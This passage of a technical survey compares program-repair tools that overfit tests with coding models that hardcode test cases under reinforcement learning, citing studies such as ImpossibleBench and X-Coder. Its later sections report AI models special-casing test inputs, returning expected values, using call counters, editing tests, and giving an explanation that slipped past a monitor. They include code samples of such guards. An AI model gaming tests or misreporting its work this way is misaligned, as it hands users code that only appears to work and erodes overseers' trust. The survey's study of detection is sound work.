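UnsatGuided always drops the test at 8, which directly contradicts a developers' test. Whether it drops the test at 9 depends on which conditions the repair tool can write. If the tool can only compare `q` with one threshold, it can't give the discount at 8 and 12 but not at 9, so UnsatGuided drops the test at 9. If the tool can write `q > 10 || q == 8`, UnsatGuided keeps that test, and the tool can no longer return the shop's rule, which gives a discount at 9.

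The filter is therefore weakest for tools that can easily write special-case guards. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy program in which conditions can contain only `<`, `>` and "and". Such a condition on one variable always describes an unbroken range, so a wrong answer in the middle of the range produces a contradiction. If the tool could also use "or" and `==`, it could make an exception for that one input.

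### One more correct patch

EvoSuite makes random choices, so Yu and colleagues repeated the procedure 30 times for each bug, except for two slow ones, which they ran 10 times each. The final patch differed from Nopol's original in 702 of the 1,220 runs. For 34 of the 42 bugs, the patch changed in at least one run.

To measure the effect, they ran the patched programs on the generated tests from all the runs. They first used the developers' fixed version of each program to correct the wrong expected results, which a real repair tool could not do.

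| | Before UnsatGuided | Effect of UnsatGuided |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with regressions | 19 | fewer failures for 16 bugs, more for 2 |
| Patches with incomplete fixing | 13 | fewer failures for 2 bugs, more for 2 |
| Correct patches | 2 | 1 gained, none lost |

For six bugs, every run eliminated all the regressions that the tests could detect.

The new correct patch was for Math85, the root-finding bug that Nopol had patched with the contradictory guard `fa * fb < 0.0`. In 21 of 30 runs, Nopol replaced it with `fa * fb != 0.0`, which excludes only zero and makes the program equivalent to the developers' version.

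The contradictory patch passes every generated test, so the tests' expected results alone can't have ruled it out. The change may come from Nopol's rule that a precondition must be true in every recorded passing test.

The procedure is slow because it runs Nopol once per generated test. Its average running time was an hour or less for 28 bugs, but more than 10 hours for three, including about 24 hours for Math24.

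### Why a narrow guard survives

A regression occurs on an input that the buggy program handled correctly, so EvoSuite records the right answer for that input. The generated test for input 3 fails with the condition `q > 10 || q != 5`, so the repair tool has to find a different condition.

Incomplete fixing occurs on inputs that the buggy program handles wrongly, and the expected output of a generated test on such an input is always wrong. The patch `q > 10 || q == 8` passes the generated tests at 3, 9 and 15, but the shop's rule fails the one at 9. If the tool keeps that test, the narrow guard `q == 8` is less likely to be replaced than it was before.

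For 25 of the 42 bugs, this problem didn't even arise, because EvoSuite never generated a test with a wrong answer. The generated tests simply contained no information about the inputs that needed fixing. For the other 17 bugs, the results were:

- For four bugs, UnsatGuided dropped every test with a wrong answer. Nopol's original patches already handled those inputs correctly.
- For 13 bugs, it kept some or all of them. Nopol's original patches still failed on some of those inputs.

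The filter worked when the fix was already complete, as measured by the tests, and failed otherwise. For nine of the 13 bugs with incomplete fixes, the fix remained as incomplete as before. Yu and colleagues suggest that a bad test may occasionally help by leading Nopol to a different patch that happens to cover more of the bug.

UnsatGuided also drops good tests. For Math40, Nopol rejected 13 of about 28 generated tests per run for reasons other than running out of time. UnsatGuided removed no tests with wrong expected outputs for this bug, so all 13 must have agreed with the developers' version. Perhaps Nopol could not synthesize a condition that satisfied them.

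### The 2017 preprint

In an earlier version of the study, *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017) call the results of what appear to be the same Nopol runs "disappointing" because they gained only one correct patch. The later paper calls the method effective against regressions because it also counts partial improvements, such as a patch that breaks fewer inputs than before. Both descriptions are fair, but a user who needs a correct patch gains little from a wrong one with fewer regressions.

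The preprint assesses correctness more thoroughly. It reports how many of the runs for each bug ended with a correct patch, while the later paper assesses one randomly chosen new patch per bug. Math85 is still the only bug for which adding tests improved correctness.

The preprint also describes a method for jGenProg, called MinImpact. It lets jGenProg collect plausible patches for two hours, runs the generated tests on each, and returns the patch that fails the fewest. This changed the patch in 615 of 810 runs but produced no correct patch for any new bug. For the five bugs that jGenProg had patched correctly on its own, 59 of 150 runs now ended with a wrong patch. (Some of these may be due to jGenProg's own random choices.)

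MinImpact favours patches that change the buggy program's behaviour as little as possible. In the discount example, it would prefer `q > 10 || q == 8`, which changes the result for one order size, over the shop's rule, which changes it for three. A stricter method that discarded every patch with a failing test would be even worse, because it could discard correct patches. For example, jGenProg's correct patch for Math53 failed 1.1 generated tests on average.

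Yu and colleagues suggest treating a patch that affects only a couple of inputs as probably a partial fix. This rule would flag `q == 8`, but also Nopol's correct guard in the factorial function, which matters only when the input is zero.

### Scoring patches on withheld tests

Extra tests can also serve to judge a patch after the tool has finished. Smith and colleagues had done this for GenProg and similar tools. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, did it for tools that, like Nopol, solve for an expression. (This is a separate study from the one with outside annotators.)

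They tested Angelix, its predecessor SemFix, and two variants of Angelix that use the general-purpose synthesizers CVC4 and Enumerative. The buggy C programs came from two collections, each with two independent test suites per program:

- **IntroClass** contains students' homework, such as finding the median of three numbers. The instructor wrote one suite, and a test generator called KLEE produced the other from a reference solution.
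- **Codeflaws** contains entries to programming contests. Contestants could see one suite, with about 3 tests on average, while the judges kept another with about 40. The 651 bugs in the study all involved a wrong comparison, a wrong logical operator, or a condition that needed tightening or loosening.

The tool received the instructor's or contestants' tests, and a patch counted as overfitting if it failed at least one test in the other suite. Le and colleagues also gave the tools random samples of a quarter, half and three quarters of their tests. The table shows the percentage of patches that overfitted:

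| Tool and collection | 25% of tests | 50% | 75% | All tests | Patches with all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelix, IntroClass | 84% | 81% | 79% | 75% | 81 |
| CVC4, IntroClass | 83% | 77% | 78% | 80% | 71 |
| Enumerative, IntroClass | 83% | 79% | 78% | 81% | 59 |
| SemFix, IntroClass | 83% | 86% | 86% | 87% | 99 |
| Angelix, Codeflaws | 88% | 82% | 79% | 54% | 81 |
| CVC4, Codeflaws | 96% | 90% | 94% | 84% | 91 |
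| Enumerative, Codeflaws | 94% | 88% | 93% | 87% | 92 |
| SemFix, Codeflaws | 92% | 91% | 89% | 68% | 56 |

These percentages follow from the paper's counts. Its text gives 94% for Angelix on IntroClass with half the tests, which doesn't match them.

In every case, more than half of the patches were wrong. Le and colleagues conclude that larger suites didn't substantially reduce overfitting, unlike in the study by Smith and colleagues. Most of the IntroClass results support this. But Le and colleagues compare only the three partial suites, and on Codeflaws the overfitting rates for Angelix and SemFix fall by more than 20 percentage points when the tools get the last quarter of the tests. The partial results combine five repetitions, so the comparison with the full suite is rough. Still, the Codeflaws results give some reason to think that more tests help when a suite is very small.

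In one of their examples, Angelix was repairing a median program. It inferred from the input 6, 2, 8 that two conditions should both be false. Its patch satisfied this but gave the wrong answer for 8, 2, 6. Given that input and its correct result as one more test, Angelix produced a patch that passed all the withheld tests.

Angelix normally first works out such requirements from only two tests, then adds more tests if its patch fails the rest of the suite. Using all the tests from the start reduced its overfitting rate on IntroClass from 75% to 70%, but raised it on Codeflaws from 54% to 81%. Le and colleagues attribute the increase to the small Codeflaws suites, which a weak patch can easily pass. This may explain why Angelix found more patches, but not why the number that passed the withheld tests fell from 37 to 24.

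KLEE's IntroClass tests came from a correct program, so their expected outputs were correct, which avoids the problem that EvoSuite had. Le and colleagues swapped the suites, giving the tools KLEE's tests and withholding the instructor's. The rate stayed about the same for Angelix (73%) and SemFix (88%) but rose to about 95% for CVC4 and Enumerative. The swap also changed the tests used to judge the patches, so these results don't isolate the effect of the quality of KLEE's tests.

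Even so, correct expected results clearly weren't enough. KLEE's suite runs every branch of the reference solution, but that does little to narrow the choice of condition. For the shop's rule, orders of 3 and 15 items would run both branches, and the threshold could still be anywhere in between.

### S3: staying close to the original code

If many conditions would make the tests pass, a tool can use other evidence to choose among them. ACS ranks conditions by how often other programmers use them. *S3* (Le, Chu and colleagues, 2017) describes a Java tool of the same name that gives priority to conditions similar to the original.

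S3 first works out which values the faulty expression should have had in the tests. It then lists expressions that produce those values, starting with those of the same size as the original. Among candidates of similar size, it chooses the one with the lowest total distance from the original, which combines several measures:

- The syntactic measures compare the code. They count the edits needed to turn one expression into the other, compare the kinds of elements each contains, and check whether variables and constants have moved.
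- The semantic measures concern behaviour. For conditions, S3 counts the inputs on which the old and new versions disagree. It also favours expressions that can produce all the different results seen in the tests.

S3 discards comparisons such as `a < a`, which always have the same value. It searches in stages, beginning with small changes such as `<` to `<=`. It allows constants from the tests only in the last stage because they make trivial solutions too easy to find. SPR does nearly the opposite, since its core search consists of comparisons with such constants.

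In the discount example, counting disagreements would favour the wrong patch. With orders of up to 20 items, `q > 10 || q == 8` disagrees with the original code at one order size and `q >= 8` at three. Preferring expressions of the original size helps, because `q >= 8` is as short as `q > 10`. But S3 may not reach `q >= 8`, because the number 8 appears only in a test. Before it can use 8, it can write `q + q > 10`, which passes the tests but wrongly gives the discount at 6 and 7.

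The published results are much better than this example would suggest:

| Tool | Patches for 52 homework bugs | Of these, passed all withheld tests | Patches for 100 real bugs | Of these, matched the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 22 | 22 | 20 | 20 |
| Angelix, best setting for the homework bugs | 18 | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| Enumerative | 13 | 1 | 13 | 6 |
| CVC4 | 13 | 1 | 12 | 5 |

On the real bugs, 12 of 15 patches were correct with only the syntactic measures, and 11 of 12 with only the semantic ones. Using both increased the number of correct patches to 20.

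However, the bugs suited S3's preference for small changes. All 52 homework programs were attempts at the same exercise, finding the smallest of four numbers. In the printed example, the student had used `<` in several places, and S3 repaired the program by changing some of these operators to `<=`, a change it tries in its first stage. Le and colleagues also chose real bugs whose fixes changed fewer than five lines. The results show that closeness to the original program is useful evidence that a patch is correct when the original is nearly right, but S3 found no patch for 80 of the 100 real bugs.

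### What withheld tests reveal about a single-value guard

A withheld test exposes the patch `q > 10 || q == 8` only if its order size is 9 or 10. A withheld suite with five different order sizes, chosen at random from 1 to 20, would fail to expose this patch about 55% of the time. Such a suite would fail to expose `q > 10 || q != 5`, which is wrong at six sizes, only about 13% of the time.

In larger programs, the inputs that trigger a bug may be a far smaller share of all inputs. To expose SPR's guard `regex_len == 42`, a test would need a regular expression of some other length that triggers the same bug. EvoSuite found no bug-triggering input for 25 bugs, which suggests how hard such inputs can be to find. Even after Yu and colleagues had corrected the expected results, 14 of Nopol's 40 wrong patches passed every generated test.

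When a patch fails, the failure shows that it is wrong but not what kind of condition it contains. An order of 9 items at $20 exposes both the special-case guard `q == 8` and the accidental condition `p < q`. The rates that Le and colleagues report therefore measure how many patches are wrong, not how many single out a test's input. Testing the values on either side of the original failing input would better indicate whether a patch does this. If a patch works at 8 but still fails at 9 and 10, its condition probably depends on the number 8.

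On the other hand, a correct guard passes any valid withheld test, even if it looks suspicious. A reader might reject the correct guard `fa * fb != 0.0`, for example, because it checks a single value.

If a program has a formal specification, a verifier can check a patch against it for all inputs instead of a sample, but most programs don't have one. *Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods*, by Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues, provides a collection of Java programs with formal specifications, along with test suites and versions that each contain one bug.

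## Coding models that hardcode test cases under reinforcement learning

A repair tool uses test results to accept or reject a finished patch. Developers of coding models also use test results for training, so a program that passes its tests affects what the model writes for later tasks. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and developers described models whose code checked for a test's input or returned its expected result instead of solving the problem.

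### Test results as a reward

A coding model is a language model that writes programs piece by piece according to learned probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several programs for each task, and the trainers run tests on each program. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the simplest reward, which is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make high-scoring programs more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each program with the others written for the same task. A program's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation.

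Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the shop's discount function. One contains `q >= 8`, another contains `q > 10 || q == 8`, and the other six fail. The average reward is 0.25, so before the division each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25. Training therefore pushes the model equally towards the shop's rule and the special-case guard.

Training also needs more tests than people can easily write. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes having models propose several tests for each task, then keeping those with the most agreement in a majority vote. But some expected results may still be wrong. *X-Coder* (2026), a paper on a model for programming contests, gives an error rate of 5.27% per test. A program that special-cases the input can pass a test with a wrong expected result, which a correct program would fail.

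### What counts as special-casing

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, lists seven ways in which a coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files, may pass tests without properly solving the task. One is "visible-test overfitting", which includes branching on sample inputs, expected strings or the names of a test's prepared data. Two others are forms of tampering, in which the agent changes the expected results or the software that runs the tests. Special-casing instead changes only the program, as a repair tool does.

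Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, a safety report published with the models, draws a further distinction between hard-coding and special-casing. In a passage that Taucher (2025) quotes in an online discussion, it defines hard-coding as writing solutions that directly output the expected values, and special-casing as writing solutions that aren't general enough. The second definition would cover both an accidental condition such as `p < q` and a check for one test's input.

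*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more practical criteria. Its auditing system looks for numbers and strings that appear in both the patch and the tests, then judges whether each match is suspicious. It also looks for chains of `if` statements that cover exactly the tested inputs, and tries slightly different inputs to see if the program still works. In the discount example, looking for matching numbers would flag both `q == 8` and the correct `q >= 8`, but trying an order of 9 items would distinguish them.

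### Test names and expected strings in the code

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models coding tasks whose tests contradict the written description. It adapts contest problems from LiveCodeBench and bug reports from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real Python projects. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, for example from `f(2) == 4` to `f(2) == 5`. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds the contradictory one.

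The instructions told the models to follow the description, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. Zhong and colleagues therefore count any program that passes as cheating.

One task concerned Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation, and the mock objects it uses in place of missing software. GPT-4.1 added this to the code that looks up an object's attributes:

```
if key == 'other_method' and cls is not _MockObject:
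    def method(self):
        return "different_string"
```

The name `other_method` comes from the test, and `different_string` is the test's expected result. The structure is the same as ACS's inserted `if (c) return v`, except that the value comes from a newly created method.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a more elaborate version for a database client. Its code compared four settings with the exact values in the test, stored the result in a variable called `is_test_case`, and counted the calls. On the second call it returned the database name `conflicting_dbname`. Zhong and colleagues classify this as call counting, but the code also contains a special-case guard.

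Some of these were more common than others. Claude Opus 4, which the researchers used to sort the passing runs, classified most of the OpenAI models' passes on the one-off tasks as special-casing. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. GPT-4.1 had only 13 passing runs to classify on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, across two combined set-ups of 349 tasks each.

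The type of contradiction probably explains part of this. A check for the input 2 is enough to pass `f(2) == 5` when the original test is gone. If both tests remain, an ordinary function can't return 4 and 5 for the same input, so the program needs something like a call counter or an object that compares equal to everything. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in the classification more than 14% of the time.

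GPT-5's cheating rate on the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks was only 2.9% (three of 103). The models had no tools here and could not edit the tests, so this is a cleaner measure of cheating within the program itself. But the researchers didn't check the altered tests against known solutions, so even some of these three tasks may be faulty.

These percentages show how the models responded when the tests and the description disagreed, which left no legitimate way to pass. They therefore don't measure how often the models special-case tests in ordinary work.

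### A constant in Open Library

Yao and colleagues found a less obvious case in code for Open Library, an online book catalogue. When the site moves users' notes from one work to another, a user may already have a note for the same edition at the destination. The task was to keep both notes in such a conflict, move any other notes, and report the number of conflicts.

Whenever there was a conflict, GPT-5.6 Sol's patch abandoned the entire update and reported a hardcoded count of 1. The patch passed because the benchmark's test contained one conflicting note and no others that could be moved. With two conflicts, it still reports 1 instead of 2.

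To find such errors, Yao and colleagues used a GPT-5.5 agent to compare each passing patch with the task's requirements and write new tests for suspected violations. A test counted against the patch only if the reference solution passed it, the patch failed it, and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour being tested. The Open Library patch failed three such tests. One varied the number of conflicts, another added a note that could be moved, and the third called a helper function that still deleted conflicting notes.

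Yao and colleagues present this as a case of reward hacking, the general term for getting a high score without doing what the task intended. They say they make no claim about the model's intent or its knowledge of the hidden test. The example in the task description mentioned "one failure", so the model may have copied the 1 from there. With an ACS patch, we would know that the number came from the test.

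The same audit rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing solutions from several models on five benchmarks. That figure includes every confirmed violation of a requirement, not just hard-coding. For example, one GPT-5.6 Sol patch added a field for image files but never created the database column to store them.

### Fifty-six memorized answers

*X-Coder* reports a manual review of 700 programs from a model trained with test results, four for each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems. Of these, 56 (8%) hard-coded sample inputs and outputs that the model had memorized, and four more returned a constant or a crude guess.

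Of the 60 programs that hard-coded sample tests, 59 failed every hidden test. The other one also contained a correct general algorithm, which made the hard-coded samples unnecessary. Hard-coding therefore contributed almost nothing to the model's benchmark score.

Of the model's 700 programs, 566 passed and 134 failed. Hacks accounted for 59 of the failures (44%). This suggests that the model usually hard-coded answers when it had no working solution, though the finished programs don't show the order of events.

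Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, as quoted in the online post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, reports a similar pattern. When working as a coding agent, the model occasionally returned expected test values directly, typically after several attempts at a general solution had failed. User testing missed the behaviour because it was infrequent in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts.

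### A flag on 30% of attempts

The Qwen Team reports a much higher figure, with an automated review flagging 30% of Qwen-Turbo's attempts on its training tasks for visible-test overfitting. But this category covers any behaviour specialized to visible tests, and the published example shows that such judgments can be quite uncertain.

The example comes from Carbon, a PHP library for dates and times. The agent noticed that "the tests explicitly set the DEFAULT factors", meaning the standard conversion factors between units of time, and that they expected a calculation based on the calendar. It added a check for whether the program was using custom factors:

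```
$hasCustomFactors = static::$cascadeFactors !== null
    && static::$cascadeFactors !== $defaultFactors;
```

The tests clearly influenced this condition, but it could still be the right rule, since perhaps the library should treat custom factors differently from the defaults. A programmer who read the failing test to learn what the software should do might have written the same line. The Qwen Team claims only that the patch may overfit.

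### Whether training causes it

These cases show that trained models special-case tests, but not that rewarding test results makes them do it more often. Showing that would require comparing models before and after such training, or training runs that differ only in the reward. All 700 programs in the *X-Coder* count come from the trained model, and Zhong and colleagues tested finished models without changing their training.

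A model may be able to hard-code answers before an experiment's training begins. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the starting version of a Gemma model hard-coded tests almost every time the researchers asked it to. Training could still change how often it does so without being asked.

Supervised training on example solutions offers clearer evidence. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained Qwen 2 7B on Python solutions that hard-coded the answer to a test shown in the prompt, then measured how often the model's own solutions passed that test but failed two hidden ones. When the training prompts explicitly asked for hard-coding, the model was less likely to do it later without those instructions. What a model learns from hard-coded examples therefore depends partly on the instructions that accompany them. However, the researchers supplied these examples, whereas in reinforcement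 learning the model has to produce hard-coded solutions itself and be rewarded for them.

A program that fails hidden tests may contain an ordinary mistake rather than hardcoded test cases. A different paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), instead has a language model check the code for solutions that work only on the listed tests, such as a series of `if` statements that covers them.

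In the Qwen Team's data, attempts flagged for overfitting passed 51.62% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts, which implies about 64% for unflagged attempts. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that rewards discourage overfitting, because agents may overfit mainly on difficult tasks, where ordinary attempts also tend to fail.

If the training algorithm compares attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, a behaviour can become more common even when its pass rate is below average. If seven ordinary attempts at a hard task fail and a special-cased one passes, the special-cased attempt has an advantage of 0.875 before scaling. If all eight attempts at an easy task pass, each has an advantage of zero. The overall pass rates don't show which of these situations was more common.

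In another experiment, the Qwen Team compared reinforcement learning with and without a monitor that penalized suspicious ways of obtaining information. On average across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed while using a monitored shortcut was 28.57% without the monitor and 0.56% with it. Without the monitor, such shortcuts also accounted for a growing share of passing attempts as training continued.

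This is good evidence that rewarding test results can reinforce a shortcut. But the monitor's listed patterns mainly concern looking up the original fix, so the result doesn't show that the reward increased hard-coding. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a test bed for studying how reward hacking develops in reinforcement learning. It has a similar limitation because its main exploit is replacing the function that checks the answer.

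Training can apparently reduce the behaviour too. Zhong and colleagues found less cheating in Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 than in the older Sonnet 3.7. They didn't isolate the cause, and many other things may have changed between those models.

### Repair tools and trained models compared

Both systems select programs by running a finite set of tests, and neither a passing result nor a reward of 1 records why the program passed. The processes that produce the programs differ in several ways:

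| | Repair tool | Model trained on test results |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the task | the faulty program and its tests, sometimes with other people's code | a written description, often with code or sample tests, and earlier training |
| Code it can write | changes and conditions from a fixed space | any code |
| Source of a test's values | recorded runs or the test's source code | visible tests, samples, the task description or a guess |
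| Response to contradictory tests | usually no patch | sometimes a program that passes them all |
| Effect of a success | the tool returns the patch | the weights change, which can affect other tasks |

SPR's fixed space of conditions matters most when we interpret a guard. SPR can't write `q >= 8`, so we can infer little from its choice of `q == 8`. A coding model can easily write the correct condition. If the task description states the shop's rule and the model still writes `q == 8`, the cause must be something other than a lack of suitable expressions.

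The last row of the table needs a small qualification because some repair tools fall between SPR and a coding model trained by reinforcement learning. Prophet learned its ranking from human patches but did not update it after its own successes. Lyu and colleagues also describe RewardRepair, a learned repair model whose training uses information from running programs.

Nopol finds no patch when tests contradict each other, which is how Yu and colleagues identified bad tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could write unrestricted code, satisfied contradictory tests with a call counter that let the program give different answers to the same input. A passing result from a coding model is therefore weaker evidence that the tests are consistent than a patch from Nopol.

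### Special-case guards and intent

SPR generated the guard `regex_len == 42` by listing values and counting matches. That procedure has no representation of what regular expressions are for, or of the difference between fixing a bug and appearing to fix it. A special-case guard can therefore arise without any intent to deceive, so finding one in a model's program doesn't prove that the model meant to deceive.

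This does not show that trained models lack intentions, because two processes can produce the same code for different reasons. A model may have written a guard because it failed to find a general solution, misunderstood the requirement, treated the test as a more reliable statement of what the user wanted, or learned that passing matters more than following the description. It is often impossible to tell which from the guard alone.

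A model's comments and written reasoning can help. We could only infer from the published figures where Nopol's `-1 == b` came from. The variable name `is_test_case` leaves much less doubt that Claude Sonnet 3.7's code was meant for a particular test. Yao and colleagues print another example, in which an agent had to produce a compressed snapshot smaller than an earlier one. If the result was too large, the code cut off its end, with the comment "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". The benchmark's test compared only the lengths, and the damaged file passed. (This isn't input special-casing, because the condition depends on the output's size.)

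A model's account of its code may mention the test or its requirement, but this doesn't prove that the account completely or accurately explains how the model produced the code. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 justified preferring outdated settings as "backward compatibility", although the task was to stop relying on them. A monitoring model accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the explanation was a deliberate excuse or a misunderstanding.

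Yao and colleagues instruct their auditing agent to use transcripts only as supporting evidence. A solver's output includes no written reasons, but the solver's formula and search procedure explain the result more completely than a model's comments explain its code.

### What instructions change

Researchers can also vary the instructions and observe the effect. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. In the loosest, they asked for a program that followed the description and passed all the tests. In the strictest, they told the model to stop if it found a flawed test and not to shape the code around the tests.

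GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest, while o3's fell from more than 85% to 33%. Both models still cheated on more than 85% of the tasks when the prompt only left out the request to pass all the tests. An input check alone can't pass these conflicting tests, so the models probably used call counters and similar devices, but the rates still measure how readily they fitted a program to its tests.

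The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the conflicting tasks under a looser prompt and still 54% under the strict one.

A developer can restrict the expressions a solver may use but can't instruct it to avoid special-casing. For example, removing equality from SPR's conditions would always rule out `q == 8`. Instructing a coding model not to special-case changes the probability that it will, by an amount that depends on the model and the task.

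The results show that these models could respond without special-casing, and that describing the unwanted behaviour could steer them away from it. That is compatible with intention, but also with learned associations between certain instructions and certain kinds of code. The remaining violations show, as a solver's guard can't, that the model produced the code despite an explicit instruction against it.

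Cheating also fell when Zhong and colleagues let agents request human intervention and end the task. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks dropped from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The OpenAI models apparently did much of their cheating because they had to continue after a failed submission. ACS likewise avoided many wrong patches by returning no patch.

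### The argument that the likeness is superficial

There is a good case that comparing repair tools with coding models obscures more than it explains. Both work until a finite set of tests passes, but so do human programmers, so this similarity is too general to explain anything specific about models. The repair tool worked as its developers intended, because the tests were its specification. A model that is also given a written description has more information and can depart from what the user asked for. On a one-off *ImpossibleBench* task, a Nopol patch that passed would not contradict any instruction Nopol had received.

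The remedies also differ, because a model doesn't need a larger set of expressions, as SPR did. Rewarding a wrong program during training may affect many programs the model writes later, whereas a wrong patch from SPR affects only one.

These are strong reasons not to treat SPR as a small-scale model of how a language model behaves. But the comparison still explains why tests accept the resulting code. The Open Library test never includes a second conflict, so it would accept the constant 1 whether a person, a repair tool or a language model wrote it.

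*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested models on tasks that made hard-coding easy. It found that a language model reading the code was highly effective at identifying unambiguous reward hacking, and that adding withheld tests improved detection only slightly. Large programs are harder to judge. Zhong and colleagues' monitoring models caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench.

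Some developers now use such judgments during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that examines submissions that have passed the tests and gives zero reward to those it classifies as successful hacks. Training then no longer favours `q == 8` over a failed attempt if the judge recognizes it as a special case, but a guard that the judge misses receives the same reward as `q >= 8`.
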